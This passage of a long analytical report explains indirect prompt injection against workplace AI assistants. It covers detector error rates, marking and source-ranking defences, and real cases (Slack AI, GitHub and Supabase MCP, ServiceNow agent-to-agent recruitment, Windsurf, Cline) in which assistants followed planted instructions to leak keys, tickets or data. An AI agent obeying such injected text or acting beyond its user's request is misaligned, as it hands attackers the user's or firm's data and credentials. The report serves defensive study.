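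The detection rate is the share of attacks that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that do. Raising the threshold lowers both. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore treats the quality of a classifier's scores separately from the quality of its blocking decisions. A classifier may generally score attacks higher than harmless text and still be unusable, because every threshold that catches enough attacks also blocks too much ordinary work.

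*PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular detector, found 22.8% of the attacks at its default threshold of 0.5 and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless texts. A higher threshold reduced false alarms to 1%, but the detector then found only 12.8% of the attacks.

### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

One false alarm in a hundred sounds tolerable until the number of documents is large. Suppose a firm has one million documents, of which ten are poisoned, and its filter has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The filter flags 9.9 of the ten poisoned documents on average. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. The chance that a flagged document is really poisoned is

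$$\frac{0.99\times 10}{0.99\times 10+0.01\times 999{,}990}\approx 0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. If someone at the firm spent a minute on each flagged document, the job would take about four working weeks and turn up ten attacks. To make half of the flagged documents real attacks, the firm would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000.

Ten in a million is an invented figure, but it is close to a measured rate. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found a little over 12,000 injections.

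Checking long documents piece by piece makes the problem worse. If the filter flags a document whenever any of its *N* pieces scores too high, and the false-alarm rate for each piece is *p*, the rate for the whole document is $1-(1-p)^N$. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document split into 402 overlapping or adjacent pieces, where a false-alarm rate of 1% per piece becomes 98% for the document. The formula assumes that errors on different pieces are independent, which is probably untrue within one document, so the true figure may be lower. Under that assumption, keeping false alarms at 1% per document would require a rate of about one in 40,000 per piece.

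A firm can reduce the filter's workload by checking only the passages that a search returns. If its staff ask 1,000 questions a day and each question brings up five passages, the filter checks 5,000 passages and wrongly removes about 50. Poisoned text should also be more common in these passages than in the full collection, because the attacker wrote it to be retrieved. But the filter then has to run while the employee waits, and it may wrongly remove a passage she needs.

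### Harmless text that resembles an attack

False alarms are more common on some harmless documents than others. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and tested them on both attacks and harmless prompts. The best one scored about 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, and it flagged only about 1% of ordinary harmless text. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts chosen from public collections because they dealt with security, system prompts or instructions.

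Changing the threshold did not solve this. On a larger set that included these prompts, the detector gave about a third of the harmless texts a score of 0.9 or more, so it misclassified them with high confidence. No threshold allowed any of the three detectors to keep a standard score of 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the 872 prompts.

Shire and Kim chose difficult prompts on purpose, and most office documents are easier. Still, judging by their results, a filter at Brandt Pumps would probably disrupt the IT department's work most, because its phishing warnings describe attacks and tell people what to do.

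### What detectors find in an assistant's own data

The text an assistant reads also looks different from the prompts in many detector tests. A mail search or a calendar returns records with field names and punctuation. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined how fifteen detectors handle such records. Liu used two simulated work environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which come with the correct tool calls for each task. Running those calls with no attack and no language model produced records known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again, and labeled every record that changed as injected.

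False-alarm rates at the default thresholds ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password change. It also flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo records. Because one flagged record is enough to stop a task, these false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Liu also measured how many attacks each detector found at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, and added BIPIA, an older test that places attacks in emails, tables and answers about programming. Four of the fifteen detectors show how much the results depended on the test.

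| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo records flagged at the default threshold | AgentDojo attacks found | τ-bench attacks found | BIPIA attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A firm that chose its detector by the BIPIA results would have picked PIGuard, but PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, and it detected almost none of the AgentDojo attacks. The Horizon-Labs detector, whose training data consisted of documents and tool results with planted instructions, did best in both simulated environments, although that data included none of their attacks.

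The kind of text around an attack affected detection more than the attack's wording did. PIGuard was trained on most of the attacks in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, it detected 52.1% of those it was trained on and 55.8% of the rest. This fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise familiar attacks rather than where a text came from.

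These detectors usually aren't given the user's request, although whether an instruction is legitimate depends on it, as with Ines's order form. Liu therefore tried two small general-purpose language models as judges, giving each one the request and a tool result and asking whether the result contained instructions for something the user had not requested. The judges caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the simulated environments, fewer than the best detectors. Both models were from 2024, with seven and eight billion parameters, and Liu tried only one prompt, so a larger judge with better instructions might catch more.

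All these detection rates tend to overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Liu set each threshold using the same harmless records used in the measurement, which a firm cannot do in advance, and tested only attacks that were already public. Liu did not test commercial detectors such as Microsoft's.

### Marking untrusted text

Instead of filtering out injected instructions, developers can help the model recognise them as data. In spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, the software marks external text, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions in it. The simplest mark is a pair of tags around the passage, but an attacker can imitate the closing tag so that the rest of the passage appears unmarked. Another version puts a special character between all the words, which is harder to imitate if the software picks a new character each time.

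Marking documents adds little overhead and, unlike filtering, doesn't remove harmless ones. But it only works if the model acts on the mark. The tags that Ye and colleagues tested had little effect when the text inside them sounded like something a user would write. Marking the text with characters spread throughout it may work better.

### Training models to rank their sources

Developers also train models to give some sources more authority than others, which OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. Damianakis and Psounis compiled a ranking from several AI companies' documents. The rules that the maker trained into the model come first, followed by the platform's system prompt, the developer's instructions and the user's message. Retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, other tool results and text that the user quotes have no authority. The companies disagree about some details, such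 as how much weight the model should give its own earlier replies.

The main rule is that lower-ranking text, however official it sounds, must not override a higher-ranking instruction. Two related methods, StruQ and SecAlign, don't use a full ranking but train the model to ignore any instructions in the part of its input reserved for data.

A ranking is most useful when two instructions conflict. If the system prompt forbids sending mail to strangers and a web page contains an instruction to do so, the model should obey the system prompt. But the white paragraph in Ines's PDF calls for an additional mail search, which neither Ines nor the developer has forbidden. The notes on her order form have the same low rank, and she wants the model to follow them. In both cases the model has to work out whether Ines's request covers the instruction, which it can't do from the ranking alone.

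Both approaches remain in use, but Damianakis and Psounis say they reduce the risk without removing its cause. They report that newer automated attacks have defeated training-based defences. Filters have the same problem. Liu notes that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that defences that withstand a fixed set of attacks fail once attackers adapt to them.

### What filters are still good for

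Citing earlier studies, Zou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that detectors could find injected instructions with few errors. Two years later, that claim looks too strong in general, but it still holds for some detectors and some attacks. The recent detectors Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender found more than 70% of the attacks in both of Liu's simulated environments and flagged less than 1% of the harmless records. That is a large improvement for a firm that would otherwise let every crude attack through to the model.

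An input filter is also the easiest improvement to add, because it needs no change to the assistant or its model. Several of the detectors in Liu's test are small enough to run on every passage with little computation. Crude attacks are worth stopping because they take no skill to send. Even in two public contests, where people were trying hard, Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct entries succeeded, although their count does not show how many of the others a filter stopped.

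A filter also restricts what the attacker can write, so Aim had to disguise its email as a request to the employee. But the attacker can keep trying. If each email has an 80% chance of being caught and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

Brodt and colleagues argue that even a highly accurate classifier would not solve the problem, because an attack has several more stages after the injected text arrives. Liu is more favourable to filters but recommends them only alongside measures that limit what the assistant can do when a filter fails.

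## How does the attacker come to read data it has no right to?

A poisoned document that has passed the filter lets its author influence the model, but doesn't give them an account or password. What they can obtain depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Before the attack, the rights at Brandt Pumps were as follows.

| | May read | May write | May send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve supplier | its own files and the mail Ines sends it | the text of its quotation | email to Ines |
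| Ines | her mailbox and the purchasing folder | orders and files in the purchasing folder | email to anyone |
| Assistant, working for Ines | her mailbox and the attachments she opens | replies in her chat window | image requests to any web address |

No setting has to change for the theft to work. Borrowed access is privilege escalation in which the assistant uses its user's rights, or its own, for the attacker. If $R(x)$ is the set of items that *x* may read, the most an attacker can gain this way is

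$$R(\text{assistant})\setminus R(\text{attacker}),$$

which means everything the assistant may read and the attacker may not. If Ines has 6,000 messages in her mailbox and the supplier wrote or received 40 of them, the other 5,960 are at risk.

### What permission-limited search prevents

Many workplace assistants use permission-limited search, which returns only passages that the user is allowed to read. If Ines asks about a colleague's salary and isn't allowed to read the payroll files, the search leaves them out. This keeps each user's access separate, and a firm would be reckless to run a shared assistant without it.

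Checking the user's access rights does not restrain the author of a retrieved document. Suppose Ines saves the supplier's valve quotation in a folder that all staff can open, and Tomas, who runs payroll, asks the assistant what the firm must pay out this month. The search returns the salary list and the quotation, both of which Tomas may read. The supplier's white paragraph is now in the same context as the salaries, which even Ines could not have seen. The software checked that Tomas could read each document, but not whether the author of one was allowed to see the other.

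The attacker can therefore reach more data when the person asking the assistant has more access. A firm could limit each context to material that everyone who wrote part of it may read, but then Ines could not ask the assistant to compare two suppliers' quotations, since neither supplier may see the other's.

### What counts as an LLM scope violation

Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases like EchoLeak, in which untrusted instructions make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Goldman's article in Fortune (2025) defines it more loosely, as tricking a model into accessing or exposing data beyond what it is authorised or intended to handle. "Authorised" fits EchoLeak badly, because Copilot had permission to read the employee's files. Ravia's definition doesn't require the model to exceed its permissions, only that the instruction come from outside the organisation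 and the data from inside. Reddy and Gujral likewise describe the violation as a breach of a trust boundary.

Ravia wants a separate term because he thinks precise names lead to precise defences. His example is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. Once engineers had singled out the stack overflow, which affects the memory where a program keeps track of its running functions, they could protect the stack with a "canary", a value that reveals an overflow if it changes. He argues that the equivalent warning sign in Aim's email was the sentence that asked for information from outside the email.

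That sign is less distinctive than a damaged canary, because a legitimate email can contain it too. For example, a supplier might ask Ines to check a delivery date against her order. The definition therefore depends mostly on the user's consent.

Ravia's wording covers data that is already in the context, as it could be in EchoLeak. The attacker then needs no tool, but gets only what is already there. In other attacks, such as the one on Brandt Pumps, the injected text makes the assistant search for the secret first. The attacker can then choose the target and reach anything the assistant can access through its connection, but this requires an extra tool call or two, which the user might notice or have to approve.

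### Slack AI and the private key

Slack AI leaked a secret that the user's own question had brought into the context. Slack is a workplace chat service with private channels and public ones, which every member of a company's workspace can search. Slack AI, its assistant, searched only the public and private data the user could access, according to *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024). That included public channels the user had never joined.

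*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which the security firm PromptArmor published in August 2024, describes an attack by someone with access to the workspace. The victim keeps an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker cannot open that channel, so they create a public one, stay its only member, and post a message that mentions the key and tells the model how to answer questions about it.

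When the victim later asks Slack AI for the key, the search returns both messages. The model follows the attacker's instructions and shows a fake error message with a link to log in again. It puts the key in the link's address, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker. The answer cited only the victim's private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results.

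Slack AI looked in a private channel because of the victim's question, not because the attacker told it to. The attacker's posted message only had to be similar enough to that question to be retrieved too. PromptArmor notes that the attacker does not need to know what confidential data the victim has stored. In the demonstration, however, the message named the service that the key belonged to, so a real attacker would have had to guess at least the subject.

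Slack's reply to PromptArmor shows how easily the two sets of rights get mixed up. On 19 August, Slack judged the evidence insufficient. It said that the information requested in the first video came from a public channel, and that it was "intended behavior" for every member to be able to search such channels. If the secret had been public, Slack would have been right that nobody gained anything, since the attacker could already have read it. But in the attack PromptArmor published, the key was private and only the instruction was public.

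Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor's post. PromptArmor had demonstrated both phishing and the theft of private data, but press reports differed on what the patch fixed. SC Media described a way for insiders to send phishing links, while Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* also included data theft.

The attacker in this case was an insider, which limits the threat. But on 14 August 2024, Slack AI began to search uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages. PromptArmor thought an outsider could now succeed if an employee downloaded a poisoned PDF and uploaded it to Slack, but it had finished its tests before the change and did not try this.

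### Connectors with broad rights

In two cases from 2025, the assistant fetched the secret by following instructions in the injected text. Both involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside services. The connector, called an MCP server, gives the model a set of tools and carries out the model's requests with whatever rights the user has given the connection.

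Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through the connector for GitHub, where programmers store code in public and private repositories. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue. The researchers put instructions in an issue on a small public game project, then asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant, to review the project's open issues. The assistant read the poisoned issue, fetched data from the same user's private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

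Invariant used a test user and test data, and it gives no success rate. It also sells tools against such attacks. The mechanism is not in doubt, though. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the connector uses the user's account, so the assistant can also reach the private repositories, and that the attack exploited no bug in the connector. Invariant concludes that GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing the server.

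The task required access to only one public repository, but the connection also covered the private ones. By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to approve each tool call, which could have revealed that the assistant was reading private repositories. However, Invariant writes that many users choose to allow all calls and stop watching them.

The Supabase case went further because the assistant's connection had more rights than the people whose messages it was reading. Supabase hosts databases for software developers. Its row-level security feature controls which rows of a table each user may see, so that a customer can read only their own support tickets. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a scenario from the security firm General Analysis. A developer asks Cursor, a programming assistant, to list the latest support tickets. Cursor's connection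 uses a service role, an account type exempt from the row-level rules.

One ticket contains instructions to read a private table of integration tokens, which let programs log in to other services, and to add its contents to the ticket as a new message. If the model complies, the attacker can read the tokens by opening their own ticket. The attack relies on permission to submit tickets that the assistant reads and to see the messages it adds to them, neither of which would look dangerous to someone setting up a support system. Willison points out that most such attacks need a combination of connectors, but this connector, like GitHub's, supplied all three conditions of the lethal trifecta by itself. A read-only connection would have prevented the assistant from adding the tokens to the ticket.

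Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that the connector does not bypass row-level security and that the rules "remain fully enforced". It added that a connector may run with higher privileges, as this one had. The two accounts are compatible, since the rules can remain in force for customers while a privileged connection is exempt from them and can still be used to steal tokens.

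Supabase said it knew of no customer whose data had leaked through the connector. It had put warnings around query results, telling the model not to follow commands in them, and had tested the warnings on weaker models that were easier to mislead. Supabase admitted that these safeguards fell short, because they reduced the risk without eliminating it. It advised developers never to connect an assistant to live customer data, but acknowledged that people who build software alone with AI often work directly on the live database.

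One of its planned changes was a connector that applies the permissions and row-level rules a developer has already set. That would remove the excess rights in the support-ticket case, but it would not have helped the GitHub user, whose assistant fetched only files the user was entitled to read.

### One agent enlists another

A firm might give each assistant a narrow job to limit the access an attacker can borrow. ServiceNow, which makes software for running companies' IT help desks, offers many specialised assistants, called agents, under the name Now Assist. But Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found that a narrow agent could pass the attacker's request to one with wider powers.

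His test used two agents that ServiceNow supplied ready-made. One read incident tickets and summarised them to help sort them. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records in any table of the task family, to which tickets belong. Costello also created a user with few rights, who could open tickets but not read other people's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The low-privileged user opened a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of another, restricted ticket into this one before carrying on. If the agent could not do so itself, it was to find others that could.
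2. An administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the new ticket.
3. The sorting agent read the description, and ServiceNow's software found the Record Management agent to do the copying.
4. The Record Management agent read the restricted ticket and wrote its contents into the attacker's ticket, which the attacker could open.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout, but three default settings made the recruitment possible. The language model supported agent discovery, the function that finds a suitable agent for a task. The software put all agents deployed in the same chat channel in one team and marked each published agent as discoverable.

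In this test, the sorting agent gained the use of tools it did not have, so its narrow job offered no protection. The attacker gained the use of the administrator's rights because agents run by default with the rights of the user who started the conversation, no matter who wrote the text they are reading. The attacker would have gained less if an ordinary employee had triggered the same ticket.

In further tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where outgoing mail was set up, to email the contents of records. The attack also required the agents' tools to run without human approval. Costello reports no success rates, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not an incident.

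### ServiceNow's answer

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents had behaved as intended. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* also reports the company's position that these were intentional design choices. The company did not change the behaviour, but it updated its documentation to explain the settings and their risks more clearly. Costello agreed that the agents had worked as designed, but he told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI".

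It makes sense to run agents with the rights of the person asking, because an employee then cannot use an agent to see more than they could see without it, just as with permission-limited search. But ServiceNow also lets a company run an agent under a separate identity, called an AI user, which may have more rights than the person who starts the agent. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025), the access list on an agent determines only who may start it, not what it may do afterwards. When one agent starts another, the software checks the second agent's list against the identity under which the first is running. If that identity is a powerful AI user, the software does not check the rights of the person who asked, and it never checks those of the ticket's author.

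In December 2025, ServiceNow introduced role masking, which restricts an agent to a subset of the roles held by the user who started it. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes it as added security and does not mention AppOmni's test. Companies must configure role masking, and it does not apply to agents that run as AI users. It would have stopped the copying only if the agent's remaining roles did not give it access to the restricted ticket, but an agent that sorts tickets for an administrator probably needs to read most of them.

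ServiceNow also removed the Record Management agent, the helper in the ticket test, because of a separate flaw. In October 2025 AppOmni reported that someone without an account could impersonate a user by supplying that user's email address, and it used the agent to show how much damage an impersonator could do. A company may well have built other agents with similar powers.

### Was anything escalated?

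ServiceNow's position suggests an objection to calling any of this privilege escalation. If the assistant did only what its user may do, it is not obvious whose privileges rose. The administrator was entitled to read and edit both tickets, the GitHub user could have copied the private files into the public project by hand, and Ines can search her own mail.

The attacker's access increased. Before the test, ServiceNow's access rules stopped the low-privileged user from reading the restricted ticket, and afterwards that user could read its contents. The administrator's rights stayed the same throughout, so measuring them will always show no escalation. Measuring the attacker's access can also show none. If the injected text had made the agent copy a ticket that the attacker could already open, the attacker would have taken over the agent without gaining access to anything new.

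Even without an attacker, the user's rights are an unreliable measure of what an agent should do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent may pay that vendor, and the amount is within its limit, but renewing would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked it to sign. OpenAI argues that a valid credential gives an agent access to a system without authorising everything it could do there. Similarly, the administrator in Costello's test had asked for help with one ticket, and that task did not include copying another. OpenAI therefore tells companies to check that untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions.

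The objection does explain why nobody feels obliged to fix these cases. Each permission check worked correctly, and a log that records only the user's identity would show an administrator reading one ticket and editing another. OpenAI holds the person or organisation that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome. By that standard, a ServiceNow customer would be responsible for the consequences of a default setting that, according to AppOmni, often put agents in the same team without anyone realising it.

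## How can leaked information give the attacker further access?

Suppose the white paragraph in the valve supplier's PDF makes Ines's assistant search for something other than rival prices, and the assistant finds an email that the firm's IT contractor sent her last spring. The email contains an access token, a kind of password for programs, which the contractor sent so that a spreadsheet could load figures from the firm's file store. The assistant leaks the token in the image address, as it did the prices.

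The attacker can now contact the file store from their own computer. The file store checks the token, which is valid, and returns the files. The token works like a stolen password, and the assistant's safeguards don't apply because the request bypasses the assistant.

The theft can also go further than borrowed access, which never exceeds what the assistant may read. The contractor was in a hurry and issued a token for the whole file store, including payroll files that neither Ines nor her assistant can open. Let $A_0$ be everything the attacker can read through the assistant, and $R(t)$ everything that a credential *t* opens. An attacker who tries every credential they find can read

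$$A_{n+1}=A_n\cup\bigcup_{t\in A_n}R(t)$$

after each further round, until a round turns up no new credentials. Here $A_0$ is Ines's 5,960 messages, and $A_1$ adds perhaps 20,000 files. If one of those files contains a database password, $A_2$ adds the database. Brandt Pumps can work out $A_0$ from the assistant's settings, but for the rest it would have to know where its staff have left passwords lying around.

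### What each kind of leak opens

| What leaks | What the attacker can do with it | Is the assistant still needed? | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or tool descriptions | find out which tools exist and which run without approval | yes | restricting the tools |
| Token, API key or password | log in to the service it belongs to | no | revoking it |
| Password-reset message | set a new password and lock the owner out | no | recovering the account |
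| One-time login code | complete a login that the attacker has started | no | ending the session |

One-time codes are the hardest of these to use. They usually expire within minutes, so the assistant has to read the message soon after the attacker starts the login, and the attacker often needs the password as well. Reset messages have a similar time limit, but anyone who knows Ines's address can usually request one. A token may work for years, so even an old email can contain a usable one.

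System prompts give no access by themselves. They are much easier to obtain than the other three, since an attacker with an account can ask the assistant for its prompt.

### How often applications leak their prompts

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 public applications, 200 from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and the agent-building services of ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They sent every application known prompt-stealing requests from public collections, repeating each request ten times. Where they could reach the developer, they asked whether the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in content and two researchers independently confirmed it.

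Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked, and the leak rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% by platform. About 52% of the applications that leaked, or roughly 553, had instructions not to reveal the prompt. That figure alone doesn't show how much such instructions help, because it excludes the 136 applications that didn't leak. But even if all 136 had such instructions, about 80% of the applications with them (553 of 689) would have leaked.

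Every leaked prompt revealed how the application was supposed to work, which is enough to copy it. Far fewer contained anything that would help with a further attack. Workflow details, such as which tools the application calls and with what inputs, appeared in 5.1% of the prompts, and access secrets in 1.6%, or about 17 applications. Access secrets include private service addresses and system identifiers as well as keys, so the number of working credentials was probably smaller. The developer of a popular travel planner had put a key for the mapping service Amap in the prompt so that the model could plan routes. Anyone who obtained the prompt could have used the key at the developer's expense. The developer cancelled it after hearing from the researchers.

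These were direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. An outsider who plans to email a poisoned document to Brandt Pumps has no account there, but may be able to buy the same assistant and question their own copy first.

### Why an instruction to keep the prompt secret fails

Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They compared the average attention on the instruction to keep the prompt secret, $A_{\text{def}}$, with the average attention on the attacker's request, $A_{\text{adv}}$:

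$$\text{DAR}=\frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}}+A_{\text{adv}}}$$

If the averages are 0.001 and 0.004, the ratio is 0.2. Successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, starting with the first token of the reply. The request's tokens were a slightly better match than the instruction's for what the model was about to write. The next step of the calculation is exponential, so it enlarged this difference. A token with a matching score one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight.

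Their defence, AREA, adds a short series of trained vectors after the secrecy instruction. The training increases the model's attention to the instruction, teaches it a fixed refusal and penalises changes to ordinary replies. On Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a secrecy instruction alone left a leakage score of 6.14 on a scale from 1 to 10. AREA reduced it to 1.40, while reply quality fell from 7.64 to 7.13. A rival method, SysVec, leaked less (1.11), but its quality score was 4.36. Because AREA also trains the refusal, its success doesn't prove that too little attention to the instruction caused the leaks.

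AREA also weakened against a simulated attacker who kept rewriting the request and selected the versions whose output came closest to the true prompt. A real attacker could not make that comparison. Most of what leaked was paraphrase. This protects a developer's wording but little else, since a paraphrased list of tools is as useful to an attacker as the original.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not measure whether leaked prompts help anyone carry out another attack. They cite two published cases as evidence that such leaks do help, but the original accounts of both support a weaker claim.

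### Windsurf and EmailGPT

Windsurf is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, a researcher first read the assistant's system prompt to see which tools an injected instruction could use. The prompt included a tool for reading web pages, which the researcher found needed no approval from the user. The researcher then put instructions in a source code file. When a developer asked the assistant to analyse that file, the assistant read the project's `.env` file, where programmers often keep keys and passwords, and sent the contents out in a web request.

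The leaked prompt saved the researcher some searching, but the attack worked because the tool could contact any site without approval. Hiding the prompt would have left the tool just as exposed. The `.env` file was the more dangerous leak, because an attacker could use any keys in it without Windsurf. The researcher reported the flaw in May 2025, got no answer to later questions about a fix, and published three months later without the attack text.

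The second case, CVE-2024-5184, concerns EmailGPT, a browser extension that helped people write emails in Gmail. Yang and colleagues describe it as a system prompt leak that also bypassed controls and disclosed data. In the original advisory, Alshehri (2024, *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory*) writes that anyone with access to the service could make it reveal its built-in prompts, run unwanted prompts, or both. He does not describe an attack in which revealing the built-in prompts led to running unwanted ones. He lists the damage as lost intellectual property, denial of service and the cost of repeated calls to a paid model, and does not mention any other person's email. The severity score of 6.5 out of 10 reflects only a loss of confidentiality, even though the advisory also lists denial of service.

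### From a GitHub issue to Cline's publishing tokens

Stolen credentials led to further access at Cline, an open-source programming assistant. In December 2025, the project set up Anthropic's model Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. Anyone could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked. The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it on 1 January 2026. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an attacker could use a single issue to obtain the project's publishing tokens.

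The issue's title went directly into Claude's prompt. A title that presented installing a certain package as a necessary first step could make Claude install it. The package contained a script that ran during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect it first. Claude complied in every attempt Khan made on a copy of the project.

At this point the attacker controlled only the sorting job, which could read the public code and write to issues. The only secret it could reach directly was the API key for Claude. But GitHub let it share a cache (files stored to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could not overwrite files in the cache, but could fill it with junk until GitHub deleted the old entries, then add altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would load these and run the attacker's code, which would have access to the publishing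 tokens.

Cline's tokens for test versions gave the same access as its tokens for final versions. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension link a token to the publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both versions. On npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, the test and final versions of Cline's command-line program belonged to the same package.

### What the attacker actually used

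Cline did not act on Khan's report until he published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes it removed the sorting job and started replacing its tokens. Writing for Cline in *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) admits that someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page they used to check didn't list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens.

On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. He passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, eight days after Claude's sorting job was removed, someone used the old npm token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line program.

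The token was certainly stolen and used, but it is less certain how the thief got it. Rizwan describes only what an attacker could have done with the sorting job. Khan found failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by his own public tool for poisoning caches, but he could not tell whether the intruder had come in through an issue.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) searched archived GitHub records and found the likely entry point. On 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article, an unknown account opened an issue on Cline's own repository with an injected instruction in the title, then closed it about five minutes later. The wording closely followed tests on a copy of the project that Khan had left public. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Khan has said he never openly tested on Cline's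 own repository.

The issue, the cache failures and the stolen token fit together well, and Bargury is highly confident that one person was behind all three. But the account no longer exists, and nobody has published a log that shows the token being stolen. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had tested another company's repository the day before.

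### What harm followed

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Its only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. Rizwan reports that no user data was accessed and that an audit found no other unauthorised releases.

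This was mostly luck, because whoever held the token could have published malware instead. The malware would have run on developers' computers with the developers' own access to code and keys. The nightly job also had tokens for the editor extension, and Cline had recently celebrated five million installations of it. Cline did replace those tokens on 9 February, but by then they had been exposed for seven weeks.

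Cline's later repairs covered the credentials as well as the assistant. Jobs that publish software no longer use the cache, and npm publishing no longer depends on long-lived tokens. Cline must also now test that a revoked credential has stopped working.

### Is a leaked system prompt a vulnerability?

The security foundation OWASP argues in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and should keep credentials out of it. OWASP attributes the real risk to the underlying design, such as storing secrets in the prompt or leaving permission checks to the model. If Brandt Pumps wrote in the prompt that only managers may see salaries, an attacker who read it would know to pose as a manager. The payroll server should enforce that rule instead of the model.

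Others treat the leak itself as a flaw. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks that Yang and colleagues reported as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The researchers consider prompts valuable intellectual property and cite OWASP's inclusion of prompt leakage among its top ten risks, although OWASP's explanation only partly supports them.

The cases mostly support OWASP's position. The travel planner was vulnerable because its prompt contained a key, and Windsurf was vulnerable because one of its tools had no approval step. Cline's sorting prompt was in a public file that also listed the tools Claude could use. Hiding that file might have delayed an attacker, but Claude would still have been able to run commands for strangers.

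OWASP's position is less convincing for rules that the model itself has to follow. Yang and colleagues found instructions for resisting jailbreaks and injections in 0.8% of the leaking applications, mainly on one platform. A developer can't always move such a rule out of the prompt, as they could a key, and an attacker who reads it knows what to avoid. OWASP argues that attackers can work out many of these rules by watching how the application responds, which is probably true but takes longer than reading them.

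In August 2026 OWASP renamed the category to "hidden context exposure". Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that it now covers any context not meant for the user that an attacker can read back. The wider category makes the advice about secrets harder to follow. The developer who writes the system prompt can check it for keys before releasing the assistant, but nobody checks everything else the assistant may read, which at Brandt Pumps includes whatever the IT contractor has emailed to Ines.

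## How does the stolen data leave the system?

An attacker can't use the contractor's token until it leaves the assistant's context. Most safeguards at this stage monitor only one kind of traffic, so whether anyone can notice the theft depends largely on which computer makes the outgoing request.

| How the data leaves | Example at Brandt Pumps | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The user's browser contacts the attacker | Ines's chat window loads an image with the prices in its address | the firm, through browser rules and its own network logs |
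| The provider's servers contact the attacker | the assistant opens a web page with the prices in its address | the assistant's provider |
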